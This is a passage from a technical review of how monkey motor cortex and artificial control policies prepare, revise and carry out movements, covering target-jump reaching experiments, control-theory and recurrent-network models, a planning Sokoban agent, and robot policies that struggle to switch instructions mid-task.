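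### A target that jumps after the go cue

Two monkeys, K and S, performed the delayed-reach task with targets 10 cm from the centre. The target stayed in place on 80% of trials. On the other 20%, it jumped to a new position 45° to 180° away, at a random moment after the go cue but before the hand moved. The monkeys earned juice only by touching the final target.

The initial direction of the reach depended on the time between the target's jump and the start of the movement. With less than about 100 ms, the hand almost always set off towards the first target and had to turn mid-reach. With more than about 160 ms, it usually headed for the final target from the start. The size of the jump did not significantly affect this timing. Ordinary reaches began on average 335 ms after the go cue in monkey S and 282 ms in monkey K, so the monkeys could change a plan in much less time than they normally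 took to start moving. Ames and colleagues infer that a normal reaction time mostly reflects the time needed to trigger the movement, and that the plan is usually ready sooner.

The researchers sorted the jump trials by which way the monkey's hand set off. Below, a jump is "late" if the hand set off towards the first target and "early" if it set off towards the final one.

### Two ways to correct a reach

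According to the direct response hypothesis, neural activity goes straight from the pattern that produces the first reach to the pattern that produces the second. According to the always prepare hypothesis, motor cortex has to set up every new movement in the preparatory dimensions, even if the arm is already moving. The two hypotheses make different predictions only for late jumps, because after an early jump the preparatory dimensions are still active and the plan can change there before the movement begins.

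The two-number toy policy shows the difference. Its state is (a, b), where a holds the goal during preparation and b is the hand's velocity. Suppose the goal changes from +1 to −1 just after the hand starts to move.

| Hypothesis | Before the correction | During the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct response | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Always prepare | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) |

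During the movement, a is 0 whatever the goal, so it contains no error to correct. Under the direct response hypothesis, it stays at 0 while b changes. Under the always prepare hypothesis, the new goal appears in a while b still carries the hand towards the old one. A probe on a then gives the new goal, and a probe on b gives the old one. The pooled probe, which was perfect as long as the goal stayed the same, gives a + b = 0, which matches neither goal.

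### A signal for when to move

To relate the jump to the monkey's commitment, Ames and colleagues needed to know when the brain had begun to launch the reach on each trial. They used a signal that indicates when a movement will start but not where it will go. Kaufman, Seely and colleagues (2016) had identified such a signal in *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing*. It changes in much the same way before reaches in every direction, and the dimension of neural activity space that carries it is called the trigger dimension.

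Ames and colleagues found this dimension by training a classifier on trials without a jump, pooling all reach directions. The classifier learned to distinguish activity 360 to 180 ms before movement onset from activity between 120 ms before and 60 ms after onset. On trials not used for training, it classified 99% of time points correctly in monkey K and 86% in monkey S. Activity along the trigger dimension began to change about 150 ms before the hand moved. They defined the neural trigger as the first time after the go cue that this activity crossed the classifier's boundary.

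The monkey was more likely to set off towards the first target when the trigger came before the jump, and towards the final target when it came after. Using only the interval between the two events, Ames and colleagues predicted the target of the initial movement with a median accuracy of 87% in monkey K and 74% in monkey S. Accuracy was probably lower in monkey S because its recordings averaged 12 units a day, compared with 76 to 117 in monkey K. When the researchers used equally few units from monkey K, prediction accuracy fell to a similar level.

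The prediction is partly expected, because the trigger marks imminent movement and behaviour alone already shows that the time between the jump and the movement largely determines where the reach begins. The trigger is still useful because it is available before the hand moves and carries almost no information about the target, so researchers can separate commitment to moving from the choice of where to move.

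### Preparatory activity while the arm is moving

Ames and colleagues then used the method of Elsayed and colleagues to find orthogonal preparatory and movement subspaces, again using only trials without a jump. They also required both subspaces to be orthogonal to the trigger dimension. The table shows how much of the variance between reach directions each subspace captured.

| Subspace | Delay, monkey K | Movement, monkey K | Delay, monkey S | Movement, monkey S |
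|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | 72% | 1% | 68% | 9% |
| Movement | 1% | 71% | 11% | 62% |

To follow the correction, they measured how far activity on jump trials was from activity during ordinary reaches to the final target:

d(t) = ‖x_jump(t) − x_final(t)‖

They computed this distance at each moment, separately in each subspace. For comparison, they also computed the distance between ordinary reaches to the first and final targets, which is the gap a direct response would have to close. In the toy policy, a is 0 during both ordinary movements, so the gap along a is 0. Under the direct response hypothesis, d stays at 0 along a, while under the always prepare hypothesis it rises to |−1 − 0| = 1.

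After late jumps, the distance d in the preparatory subspace rose to a large peak that lasted into the movement. This peak was significantly greater than the distance between the two ordinary reaches in both monkeys (P < 0.001). Ames and colleagues found this at every jump angle except 45° in monkey S. In the movement subspace, d stayed at or below the distance between the ordinary reaches, as expected if activity moved fairly directly from one pattern to the other.

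This result contradicts the direct response hypothesis. It also means that both subspaces were active at once, and Ames and colleagues conclude that the monkeys were preparing one movement while making another. The analysis averaged over trials, which can make events that alternate from trial to trial look simultaneous. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the hand was already moving on every trial that contributed to the later part of the peak.

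Labeling phases by the clock, or by whether the hand was moving, would mark this whole period as "execution." That label would correctly describe the arm but not show which computations were running in the motor cortex.

### Whether the activity is really preparation

Ames and colleagues define preparation as activity in the dimensions that are normally active during the delay. To call activity in those dimensions "preparation" when it appears during a movement is a reverse inference, because it reasons from a pattern of activity back to the process that usually accompanies it. The strength of such an inference depends on how often the pattern occurs without the process:

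P(preparing | active) = P(active | preparing) P(preparing) / P(active)

Suppose a monkey is equally likely to prepare again or not after a late jump, and preparing again always activates these dimensions. If nothing else activates them, activity there proves that the monkey is preparing again. If the jump activates them half the time even without new preparation, the probability that the monkey is preparing again, given activity there, is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 67%.

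Ames and colleagues state the two assumptions behind their definition. The first is that activity during the delay is preparatory. This is supported by evidence that monkeys react faster after a delay and that trial-to-trial variation in delay activity is related to their reaction times. The second is that preparation always uses the same dimensions. Evidence for this comes from Lara and colleagues, who found activity in the same subspace before reaches with no imposed delay. If the late jumps had evoked no preparatory activity, the result would have been ambiguous, because the monkeys could have prepared the correction in other dimensions.

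The activity may instead have been a response to seeing a new target. Ames and colleagues derived the preparatory dimensions from the first 300 ms after the target appeared, whereas Elsayed and colleagues waited 150 ms before starting their window. Information about a target reaches the motor cortex about 50 ms after it appears, so the dimensions may include a visual response as well as a plan, and every jump makes a target appear somewhere new. To test this, an experimenter could wait until the monkey is reaching and then flash a target it has learned to ignore. If the preparatory dimensions responded as strongly as they do to a jump, the case for preparation would be much weaker.

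Alternatively, the activity may have been part of the correction itself. Ordinary reaches don't require the arm to brake and turn, and some of the activity that produces this movement could fall into the dimensions labeled preparatory. The distance d does not exclude this, because it shows only that activity differed from that of an ordinary reach, not that it resembled a plan for the final target. In an example from monkey K, activity overshot the pattern for the final target, and in one from monkey S it first moved in the wrong direction. A better test would compare the activity after a late jump with the pattern for the final target during the delay. Lara and colleagues made a similar comparison for reaches to moving targets and found a close match.

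*Neural dynamics of reaching following incorrect or absent motor preparation* (2014), by the same three researchers, also complicates the conclusion. When the target switched and the monkey had prepared the wrong reach, activity bypassed the state normally held during the delay. This conflicts with the 2019 result only if preparing means arriving at one particular state. A model of the motor cortex and thalamus in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* could reconcile the two results, because it requires preparation to be accurate only in the dimensions that affect the coming movement and lets activity vary freely in the others. Preparation that interrupts an earlier plan can then end in a different state from preparation that starts from scratch and still produce the right reach.

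### Disrupting preparation

None of these recordings shows that the reach depends on the preparatory activity. *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* reports that the neural state during the delay predicts the coming movement on single trials, but notes that this doesn't show dependence either. It proposes testing for dependence by pushing activity along chosen dimensions during the delay and checking whether the reach changes in the corresponding way.

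Churchland and Shenoy published a simpler causal test in 2007. They used microstimulation, a weak electrical current through an electrode in the cortex, to disrupt activity in PMd while monkeys waited to reach, and the monkeys then started moving later. According to Lara and colleagues, the disruption removed the reaction-time advantage that a delay normally provides, as it would if the monkeys had to prepare again.

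This is good evidence for Ames and colleagues' first assumption, that activity during the delay is useful preparation. It does not test the dimensions they identified, because a current affects many neurons at once and disturbs activity in many dimensions. The current also came before the movement, so the experiment does not show whether a correction during a reach needs the same activity.

Disrupting preparation can also affect later trials. In *Causal Role of Motor Preparation during Error-Driven Learning*, Vyas, O'Shea and colleagues (2020) used microstimulation to disrupt preparation while monkeys adapted their reaches to errors. This reduced learning, probably by making the monkeys less sensitive to their errors. The effect appeared on subsequent trials but not on the stimulated ones, so an experimenter who measured only the stimulated reaches would have missed it.

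*Human Premotor Corticospinal Projections Are Engaged in Motor Preparation* comes closer to a timed intervention during movement. People followed a path with four turns while researchers briefly disrupted the premotor cortex with magnetic pulses. The pulses had an evident effect only when they came 120 to 140 ms before a turn, even though participants could see all four turns from the start. This supports the idea that the premotor cortex prepares the next part of a movement while the current part continues. However, the path never changed unexpectedly, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a new goal.

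### Following a change of mind

In the jump task, the experimenters know exactly when the goal changes, but a monkey can also change its mind without any cue on the screen. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015) tried to detect these changes of mind in monkeys choosing between two targets behind virtual barriers.

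A linear decoder was trained on forced-choice trials, in which a barrier blocked one of the two targets. The same decoder was applied throughout the delay, so any change in its output had to come from a change in neural activity. At 200 ms before movement, it identified the chosen target on 99% of forced-choice trials in one monkey and 94% in the other. When both targets were available, its output switched from one target to the other on 13% of trials, compared with 2% of forced-choice trials.

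A silent change of mind can't be observed directly, so Kaufman and colleagues checked the decoder on trials where they blocked one target during the delay. On about half of these trials, the decoder's output switched to the other target, as expected if the monkey had been planning to reach for the target that became blocked. When a barrier moved around the time of the go cue, one monkey reacted 68 ms later if the decoder had indicated the blocked target. The other monkey's 24 ms difference was not significant.

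The decoder covered activity only up to 200 ms before movement, so it could not detect later changes. On some trials a blocked target became available and the monkey switched to it, but the decoder detected a large change on only 40% of these trials. Kaufman and colleagues presume that the monkeys made the remaining switches just before or during the reach, the period in which Ames and colleagues found both subspaces active.

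Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, followed decisions while they were happening. Two monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction of motion by reaching to one of two targets. Every 10 ms, a linear decoder turned recent activity in M1 and PMd into a decision variable (DV), which is the log odds of one choice over the other:

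P(choice A) = 1/(1 + e^(−DV))

A DV of 0 means both choices are equally likely, and a DV of 3 means choice A has a probability of about 95%. Peixoto and colleagues tested these predictions by stopping the dots when the DV reached a chosen value, which prompted the monkey to answer immediately. The observed choice frequencies differed from the predicted ones by less than two percentage points on average.

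In a second experiment, the dots stopped when the DV changed sign and met criteria for a lasting change. This method detected 2,712 apparent changes of mind. They were more common when the motion was weak and corrected errors more often than they caused them, which matches earlier behavioural studies. But in monkey H, the average error in the predicted choice frequencies rose from 1.7 to 9.3 percentage points on these trials. The same DV predicted choices less accurately after a change of mind, so a decoder that works well on average may be less reliable at the moments researchers most want to detect.

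In a third experiment, Peixoto and colleagues strengthened the dots' motion in one direction for 200 ms. This influenced the monkey's choice less when the DV was already far from zero, meaning the monkey was more committed, and also less when the dots had been on the screen for longer.

These experiments tracked decisions made before the arm moved. Decoders trained while the dots were visible also worked just before the go cue, and vice versa, but decoders trained during the reach did poorly in the other periods. Even within the reach, a separate decoder for each 50 ms was more accurate than one decoder for the whole movement, because the pattern that distinguished the choices changed quickly. A readout that detects a change of mind during deliberation may therefore miss one during the reach. Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek mechanically disturbed reaches already under way and found that people do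 sometimes change their minds that late (*Changes of Mind after Movement Onset Depend on the State of the Motor System*, 2021).

### Preparing the next movement in a sequence

Motor cortex may overlap preparation with execution during ordinary skilled movement, as well as in response to a sudden change. *See and Copy* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2022), summarising work by Zimnik and Churchland, describes a practised pair of reaches as separate, independent motor processes that use the same neurons. To join the reaches smoothly, motor cortex has to prepare the second while still producing the first.

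Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplicative joint coding in preparatory activity for reaching sequence*, challenge the idea that the two plans are independent. Three monkeys saw two targets at once, memorised them, and after a go signal reached to one and then immediately to the other. If the plans were independent, the effects of the two reaches on a neuron's firing should add up:

Firing rate = a₁ cos(θ₁ − θ_PD) + a₂ cos(θ₂ − θ_PD) + c

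Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the directions of the first and second reaches, θ_PD is the neuron's preferred direction, and the other terms are constants fitted to the data. Wang and colleagues compared this with a model in which the effects multiply:

Firing rate = a₁ cos(θ₁ − θ_PD) + b cos(θ₁ − θ_PD) cos(θ₂ − θ_PD) + c

Suppose a neuron prefers rightward reaches and has a₁ = 10, b = 5 and c = 20. If the first reach goes right, the neuron fires at 35 spikes per second when the second also goes right and at 25 when it goes left. If the first reach goes left, the neuron fires less when the second goes right (5 spikes per second) than when it goes left (15). If the first reach goes straight up, the direction of the second doesn't affect the firing rate.

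The multiplicative model fitted better around the start of the first reach, and the additive model fitted better once the movement was under way. The monkeys therefore seem to have combined the two plans before moving and represented the reaches more independently during execution. Showing both targets at once may have encouraged them to plan the whole sequence in advance, so the result may not hold for sequences that show each target separately. But in a task like this one, activity during the delay depends on the second reach as well as the first, so it is incomplete to describe the delay only as "preparing the first reach".

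## When an artificial network develops separate preparatory activity

Elsayed and colleagues' simulations showed that an artificial network can learn to produce muscle activity without separating preparatory activity from movement activity, so the separation must depend on something more than learning to move.

One condition is an internal state that carries over from step to step. A recurrent network has such a state:

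h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t)

Here o_t is the input at step t and h_t is the hidden state, from which the network computes its action. If the network doesn't receive h_{t−1}, the same input always gives the same activations. It can compute a plan from the current input but can't carry that plan over to the next step. Its activations still differ between phases, because the scene looks different once the arm has moved. In a policy with little or no memory, low overlap between phases may therefore reflect only different inputs.

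A network needs memory to hold a plan, but memory doesn't guarantee separate preparatory activity, since the networks in those simulations were recurrent and so had memory. Two theories describe what else may be needed.

### Steering the network to a good starting state

*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021) treats preparation as a control problem. A network of 200 neurons models the motor cortex, and weighted sums of their firing rates set the torques at the two joints of a simulated arm. Once a reach begins, the network runs mainly on its own connections, so its state at that moment largely determines the whole movement. Before the reach, an external input u steers the network towards a suitable starting state, and switching u off starts the reach.

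The researchers define the prospective motor error M(x) as the total error the reach would have if it began now, from the current state x. Good preparation reduces this error quickly without large inputs, so it minimises

J = ∫ [M(x(t)) + λR(u(t))] dt

where R(u) is the energy cost of the input and λ sets how much that cost matters.

Many starting states lead to the same reach. Some differences between these states die out before they affect the movement, and others change the neurons' firing throughout the reach but cancel out in the torques. Only about eight of the 200 dimensions have much effect on the movement, so preparation can concentrate on those.

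These eight dimensions are potent only after a delay. The starting state for a reach produces no torque while the network holds it, but it determines the torques that follow. The goal stored in *a* had the same delayed effect in the toy policy.

If the network is linear and both costs are quadratic, the best input has two parts:

u = u* + K·δx

The first part of the input, a constant u*, would hold the network at the right starting state for a particular reach. The second part, feedback, corrects the current deviation δx from a valid starting state, using the same matrix K for every reach. Feedback made the simulated arm ready to reach accurately after about 50 ms. With the constant input alone, the network approached the starting state at the speed of its own dynamics, and reaches were still badly distorted after 300 ms of preparation.

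### Why feedback separates the two epochs

Across three kinds of network, with ten trained examples of each, the alignment index was far below chance with feedback, as in monkeys. With the constant input alone, it was close to chance, although 500 ms of preparation was long enough for both strategies to produce correct reaches.

A short calculation explains the high overlap without feedback. In a linear network, activity during the movement follows x_move(t) = e^(At) x*, where x* is the starting state and the matrix A describes the network's dynamics. If a constant input drives the same network from rest towards x*, its activity is

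x_prep(t) = x* − e^(At) x* = x* − x_move(t)

Preparatory activity then follows the movement activity with its sign reversed and a constant added, so the two epochs vary along the same directions. Feedback breaks this symmetry by quickly removing deviations in the dimensions that affect the reach, and activity in those dimensions is a large part of the movement pattern.

Feedback explains the low overlap early in preparation, but the final preparatory state was also nearly orthogonal to movement activity. The researchers attribute this to amplification. In the trained networks, as in monkeys, activity grows just after the movement starts and then dies away. In a stable network, activity cannot keep growing along its starting direction, so it has to turn into other directions.

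Two variables are enough to show the effect. Let a decay by itself while it drives b:

da/dt = −a and db/dt = 5a − b

Starting from (1, 0), the state at time 1 is (0.37, 1.84), so it has almost doubled in size and turned by 79°. Suppose the arm's command equals the second coordinate, b. If the network instead stores b at one-fiftieth of its size and multiplies it by fifty at the output, the command is the same at every moment, but the state at time 1 is (0.37, 0.037), which is only 6° from its starting direction.

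The researchers similarly transformed their trained networks to remove the growth while keeping the output, and the alignment index rose. Two networks can therefore make identical reaches even though only one separates preparation from movement, so observing the arm isn't enough to tell them apart.

The theory shows that efficient preparation tends to produce separate preparatory activity, but the networks did not learn to prepare efficiently on their own. The researchers calculated the feedback by solving the control problem, constrained the output weights so that the starting states produced no torque, and held the arm still during preparation. They propose that in the brain the feedback runs through the thalamus, and that the basal ganglia switch it on for preparation and off for movement.

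The model also predicts the effects of timed interventions. When the researchers disrupted the simulated cortex for 400 ms in the middle of a long preparation, the prospective motor error returned to its level before preparation. Feedback then corrected the activity in the important dimensions, and the reach was accurate. Deviations remained in the harmless dimensions, and when the researchers shuffled these deviations across neurons just before the movement, the reach went wrong.

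### Two weakly correlated patterns in one set of connections

In *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* (2023), Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues started from recordings of M1 in two monkeys making delayed reaches. They described each neuron by its preferred direction and tuning strength during preparation (θ_A, η_A) and during movement (θ_B, η_B). Across neurons, the preparation and movement values were only moderately correlated, at 0.4 for preferred direction and 0.3 for tuning strength.

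Their model stores both patterns in the connections between neurons. The connection from one neuron (marked ′) to another has strength

J = j₀ + j_A η_A η_A′ cos(θ_A − θ_A′) + j_B η_B η_B′ cos(θ_B − θ_B′)

The constant j₀ provides uniform inhibition. The j_A term makes neurons with similar preferences during preparation excite each other, and the j_B term does the same for movement. The full model also has a term for connections from the preparatory pattern to the movement pattern, but its fitted strength was zero.

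The weak correlation between neurons' preferred directions during preparation (θ_A) and movement (θ_B) is enough to produce most of the separation. For a target in direction φ, the preparatory pattern across neurons is roughly cos(θ_A − φ) and the movement pattern cos(θ_B − φ). In the distribution that Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues fitted, the average of cos(θ_A − θ_B) is 1/3, so the correlation between the two patterns is also 1/3. If all neurons were equally strongly tuned, the movement dimensions would capture (1/3)², or about 11%, of the preparatory variance, compared with all of it if every neuron kept its preferred direction.

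Differences in tuning strength reduce the overlap further, because the neurons that dominate one pattern often contribute little to the other. In the simulations, giving all neurons equal tuning strengths increased the overlap. The alignment index was well below chance in both the model with realistic strengths and the recordings.

Because of the remaining correlation between the two epochs, the movement pattern is already biased towards the prepared target when it becomes dominant. The connections can then strengthen this pattern without new information about direction.

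The recordings do not determine how much the connections contribute. A wide range of models fit them equally well, from one in which external inputs supply all the directional information to one with strong direction-specific connections. Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues preferred models with small external inputs, reasoning that long-range signals probably use more energy. In these models, directional input shapes the preparatory pattern and the connections largely sustain the movement pattern. But the purely input-driven model produced almost the same activity. Its activity during movement had an average correlation of 0.74 with the recordings after the best linear alignment, compared with 0.82 for a strongly connected model.

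This model takes the weak correlation between preferences from the data, so it shows how the weak correlation leads to separation but not why motor cortex has that correlation. Optimal control may explain this, because feedback keeps preparatory activity out of the dimensions that generate the movement.

### A robot arm with artificial muscles

In both theories, the designers supplied part of the answer. In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) instead looked for separation in a controller that had only learned to reach. Their flexible robot arm has twelve artificial muscles, made of fibres that contract when an electric current heats them. At every step, the controller receives the target's position and sensory signals from the arm. A recurrent layer of 512 units processes these inputs, and an output layer sets the twelve currents.

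The researchers trained the controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward. The reward penalised use of current and distance from the target, and added a bonus for coming within 2 mm of it. Without further training, the controller's average error on the physical arm was below 5 mm.

Chen and colleagues counted the first 1.2 seconds of each reach as preparation and the rest as execution. The leading principal components of the two periods were close to 90° apart, but this is weak evidence of separation because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in n dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πn)), which corresponds to about 88° in 512 dimensions and about 82° in the 30 dimensions to which the researchers had first reduced the activity. The leading components also explained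 only about a fifth of the variance, so the angle between them leaves out most of the activity.

The principal angles, which compare the whole subspaces, were mostly between 30° and 90°. At 30°, the overlap is substantial, because a direction in one subspace has three quarters of its squared length inside the other (cos² 30° = 0.75).

More than half of each period's variance lay outside the other period's subspace, compared with 97% in Lara and colleagues' first monkey. Ten random directions among 512 would leave out 98% of the variance on average, so "more than half" is weak evidence of separation. Chen and colleagues describe the two sets of activity as distinct but partly overlapping, which is a fair reading of these figures.

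### What the boundary at 1.2 seconds leaves open

Unlike the monkeys in the delayed-reach task, the robot had no go cue. Its reward provided no incentive to wait, and it could see the target throughout. The muscles take time to heat, so the arm may receive commands before it moves. The first 1.2 seconds could contain preparation, the start of the movement, or the network settling after a new target appears.

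Dividing activity into time windows can also create an apparent separation. The controller's activity rotates during a reach. A state that moves steadily around a circle changes along one axis at first and along the perpendicular axis a quarter of a turn later, so two short windows taken at those times would give orthogonal directions even though no switch had occurred.

Chen and colleagues found that the average state also differed between the two periods. They tested this by shuffling the period labels of the time points within each trial. Any slow drift would also produce a significant difference in this test, because shuffling mixes early and late points. It would be more informative to repeat the analysis with the boundary at two or three seconds, or where the motor commands change.

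The variance measures for the robot arm also differ from the alignment index in monkeys, because they compare activity at successive times instead of only the differences between targets. A controller that settled for a second and then moved could score well even if its early activity contained no plan for a particular target.

Three other results are stronger evidence. First, the researchers fitted linear mappings between neural activity and the arm's movement, and a mapping fitted to one period failed in the other. Artificial data that preserved the covariances across units, conditions and times did not reproduce the structure they had found. The mappings may still have failed partly because the arm moves differently at the start of a reach.

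Second, the output weights of an artificial controller are known, whereas researchers have to infer them in monkeys. Early activity mainly followed output-null directions and later turned towards output-potent ones. With only twelve outputs, at least 500 of the 512 dimensions are output-null, so the early result is unsurprising, but the later turn is harder to explain by chance.

Third, the angle between the leading components moved abruptly towards 90° after about 2,000 training episodes, just as the arm began to reach accurately. The number of units stayed the same, so it can't explain the change, but many other properties of the network changed at the same time. A feedforward network, which keeps no state between steps, went through a similar transition in activity and performance, so the transition isn't specific to stored preparation.

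Chen and colleagues also removed the connections of the units that contributed most to the rotation. This made reaching less accurate than removing random units did, so those units matter at some point in the reach. To test preparation, an experimenter could erase the preparatory directions during the first 1.2 seconds in one set of reaches and only afterwards in another. The controller might immediately rebuild the erased activity, because every input includes the target. Hiding the target after the first second would force the controller to rely on its stored state.

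The robot arm provides evidence that a trained controller uses partly different directions early and late in a reach, but it does not yet show a preparatory subspace like the one in monkeys.

### A plan for pushing boxes

Recurrent agents in games provide clearer evidence that a network can hold a plan and act on it. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how the game works. The agent has three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The layers update three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each update a tick.

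The researchers trained linear probes to predict what would happen on each square. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or that the agent never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes read only the 32 numbers for that square, yet they did far better than probes that received the board itself. Across the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

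The plan begins to form within the first few ticks. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, until they meet. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves at the start, the decoded plan became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

In another set of levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that leads to another box. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three moves of waiting to solve at least half when it was 14 squares long. In examples of the longest corridors, the plan at first included the fatal push. The planned route then grew backward from the far end of the corridor, and the agent dropped the push once the route reached the entrance.

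The agent usually has no waiting period and refines its plan while it acts, and it also revises the plan when the board changes. In five examples, Bush and colleagues added a wall that blocked a planned route, and the agent found another route each time. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of five examples and kept its old plan in the other two. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. They built these levels by hand as illustrations, so the counts don't estimate how often the agent adapts.

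To test whether the plan affects behaviour, the researchers edited it by adding the probe's vector for a direction, or for "never", to the activations at chosen squares. Each test level had a short and a long solution, and the edit was meant to make the agent choose the long one. In 200 levels this meant taking a longer path itself, and in another 200 it meant pushing a box along a longer route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level in the intended way.

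| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size often worked too, so disruption accounts for part of the effect. Their success rate also varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. But the probe vectors did better in every comparison, which is good evidence that the agent uses the decoded plan.

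The experiment does not show when the agent uses its plan, because at every step of the episode Bush and colleagues repeated the edit that blocked the short route. They also trained each probe on steps from all parts of an episode. Like the pooled probe in the toy policy, such a probe can stay accurate even if the information moves between directions, so its accuracy does not show whether the agent keeps its plan in the same directions while it thinks and while it acts.

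Sokoban also helps clarify what memory contributes. The agent sees the whole board before every move, so it could in principle work out a new plan each time. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet agent, which is feedforward and has to do all its planning within a single step. A network can therefore have a plan without carrying it forward, but it needs a stored state to improve the plan from one step to the next.

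### Implanting what an agent has learned about a maze

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that moved through a 10 × 10 maze but saw only the 3 × 3 squares around it, so it could not rely on its current view. Each time it reached the goal, it went back to the start of the same maze and kept its hidden state. It typically needed about 250 steps of exploration to settle on a good route. From then on, its hidden state followed a closed loop, returning to nearly the same point each time the agent repeated the route.

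The researchers started a new run with the hidden state of an agent that had already settled on its route. The typical time to settle fell from about 250 steps to about 50, so the agent largely skipped exploration.

To find which part of the hidden state was responsible, they then ranked its directions by how closely they were related to the shape of the agent's route. When they kept only the highest-ranked directions and replaced the rest with random values, the agent still settled after about 50 steps. When they replaced only the highest-ranked directions, it again took about 250. Disruption alone can't explain this difference, because the agent settled faster with most of its state randomized than with most of it intact.

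This is a timed intervention in a strict sense, since a single edit before the first move changed the agent's behavior for the rest of the run. The effect lasted because the network carries its state forward, and it also depended on the closed loop between the agent and the maze. In another test, Li and colleagues repeatedly fed the network one recorded sequence of observations, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Many of these states settled into stable loops, but only some of the loops produced the actions needed to generate the recorded observations. In a real run, the other loops would have led the agent off the route and changed its observations.

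The stability that preserves an implanted route can also hide the effect of a smaller edit. In most of the tasks Li and colleagues studied, the hidden state returned to its loop after a random disturbance. Recovery took longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, two video games in which other moving characters keep changing what the agent sees. If a disturbance shrinks by 10% at each step, only 12% remains after 20 steps. An experimenter who makes an early edit and checks the behaviour much later may therefore find no effect, even if there was one immediately after the edit.

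Li and colleagues ran the implanting experiment only in the maze, with one type of recurrent network. They also did not compare the directions that activity occupies during exploration with those it occupies once the agent knows the route. The agent clearly depends on information it stored earlier, but it may store that information in the same directions it later uses to act.

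## Policies that read their goal afresh at every step

The maze agent could keep using what it had learned because its network carried a hidden state from step to step. Many VLAs, like OpenVLA, carry nothing over and choose their next actions from the current images and the instruction alone. As *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) points out, training a policy this way assumes that the current image and the instruction are enough to choose the next action. For such a policy,

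h = f(o, I)

where o is the current observation, I is the instruction and h is the activations. The same observation therefore gives the same activations at step 60 as at step 10, apart from the effect of any random numbers the policy draws.

A serious objection to attaching times to claims about representations is that the step number has no effect of its own on a policy without memory. "Approach" only names a set of states, such as those in which the gripper is open and some distance from the bowl, so a claim about the approach phase is a claim about those states.

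The objection is right that the policy responds to its current situation, not the step number. If the arm drops the bowl and has to reach for it again, the policy will act much as it did during the first reach. Averages over a phase can also mislead. Suppose that removing the bowl's identity for one query lowers the success rate by 0.30 when the gripper is far from the bowl and by 0.05 when it is near. If 80% of the queries during approach are made far from the bowl, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. If a slower arm makes half its queries near the bowl, the average is 0.175, although the policy is the same.

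But a claim about states still has to specify which ones. The bowl's identity matters in some of the states a robot passes through but not in later ones, so "the policy uses the bowl's identity" is incomplete with either kind of label. The timing of an edit also affects final success. In LIBERO-Spatial, an edit at step 20 leaves 200 steps for recovery, while the same edit in the same state at step 200 leaves only 20.

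### A new instruction in the middle of a task

A policy often fails to switch to a new instruction even if it keeps no trace of the old one. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is on its way to close an oven and fails to respond to the new instruction "put the bowl in the sink", although it can do both tasks separately.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Causeway*, measured how often such switches fail. They started one LIBERO-Goal task, permanently changed the instruction to that of another, and let the policy continue. They ran 5,112 trials per policy across 71 pairs of tasks with different target objects. They changed the instruction at step 30 (during the approach), at step 60 (when the robot was holding an object in about 60% of trials), or after the first task. All three policies almost always succeed at the second task from its standard starting scenes.

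| Policy and condition | Switch at step 30 | Switch at step 60 | Switch after first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, new instruction only | 29.9% | 22.9% | 25.1% |
| π0.5, with Causeway | 60.9% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, new instruction only | 5.1% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with Causeway | 77.2% | 60.5% | 55.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, arm placed in a suitable pose | 95.0% | 93.1% | 49.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, new instruction only | 14.6% | 11.8% | 3.4% |
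| GR00T N1.5, with Causeway | 67.2% | 43.3% | 32.0% |

For the fifth row, the researchers moved the arm to a pose from demonstrations of the new task, just before the grasp, and left the rest of the scene unchanged. OpenVLA-OFT then usually completed the new task if the switch came during the first one. So it could still follow the new instruction, but the arm's position had prevented it from doing so. It succeeded less often when the switch came after the first task, partly because completing that task can rearrange the scene.

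Wang and colleagues also took fixed observations from the first task and compared the movements each policy produced under the old and new instructions. In all three policies, the difference shrank by a factor of ten to a hundred before the gripper touched the object. The new instruction still changed the activations at the text positions, so a probe at those positions could detect the new goal while the arm moved toward the old one.

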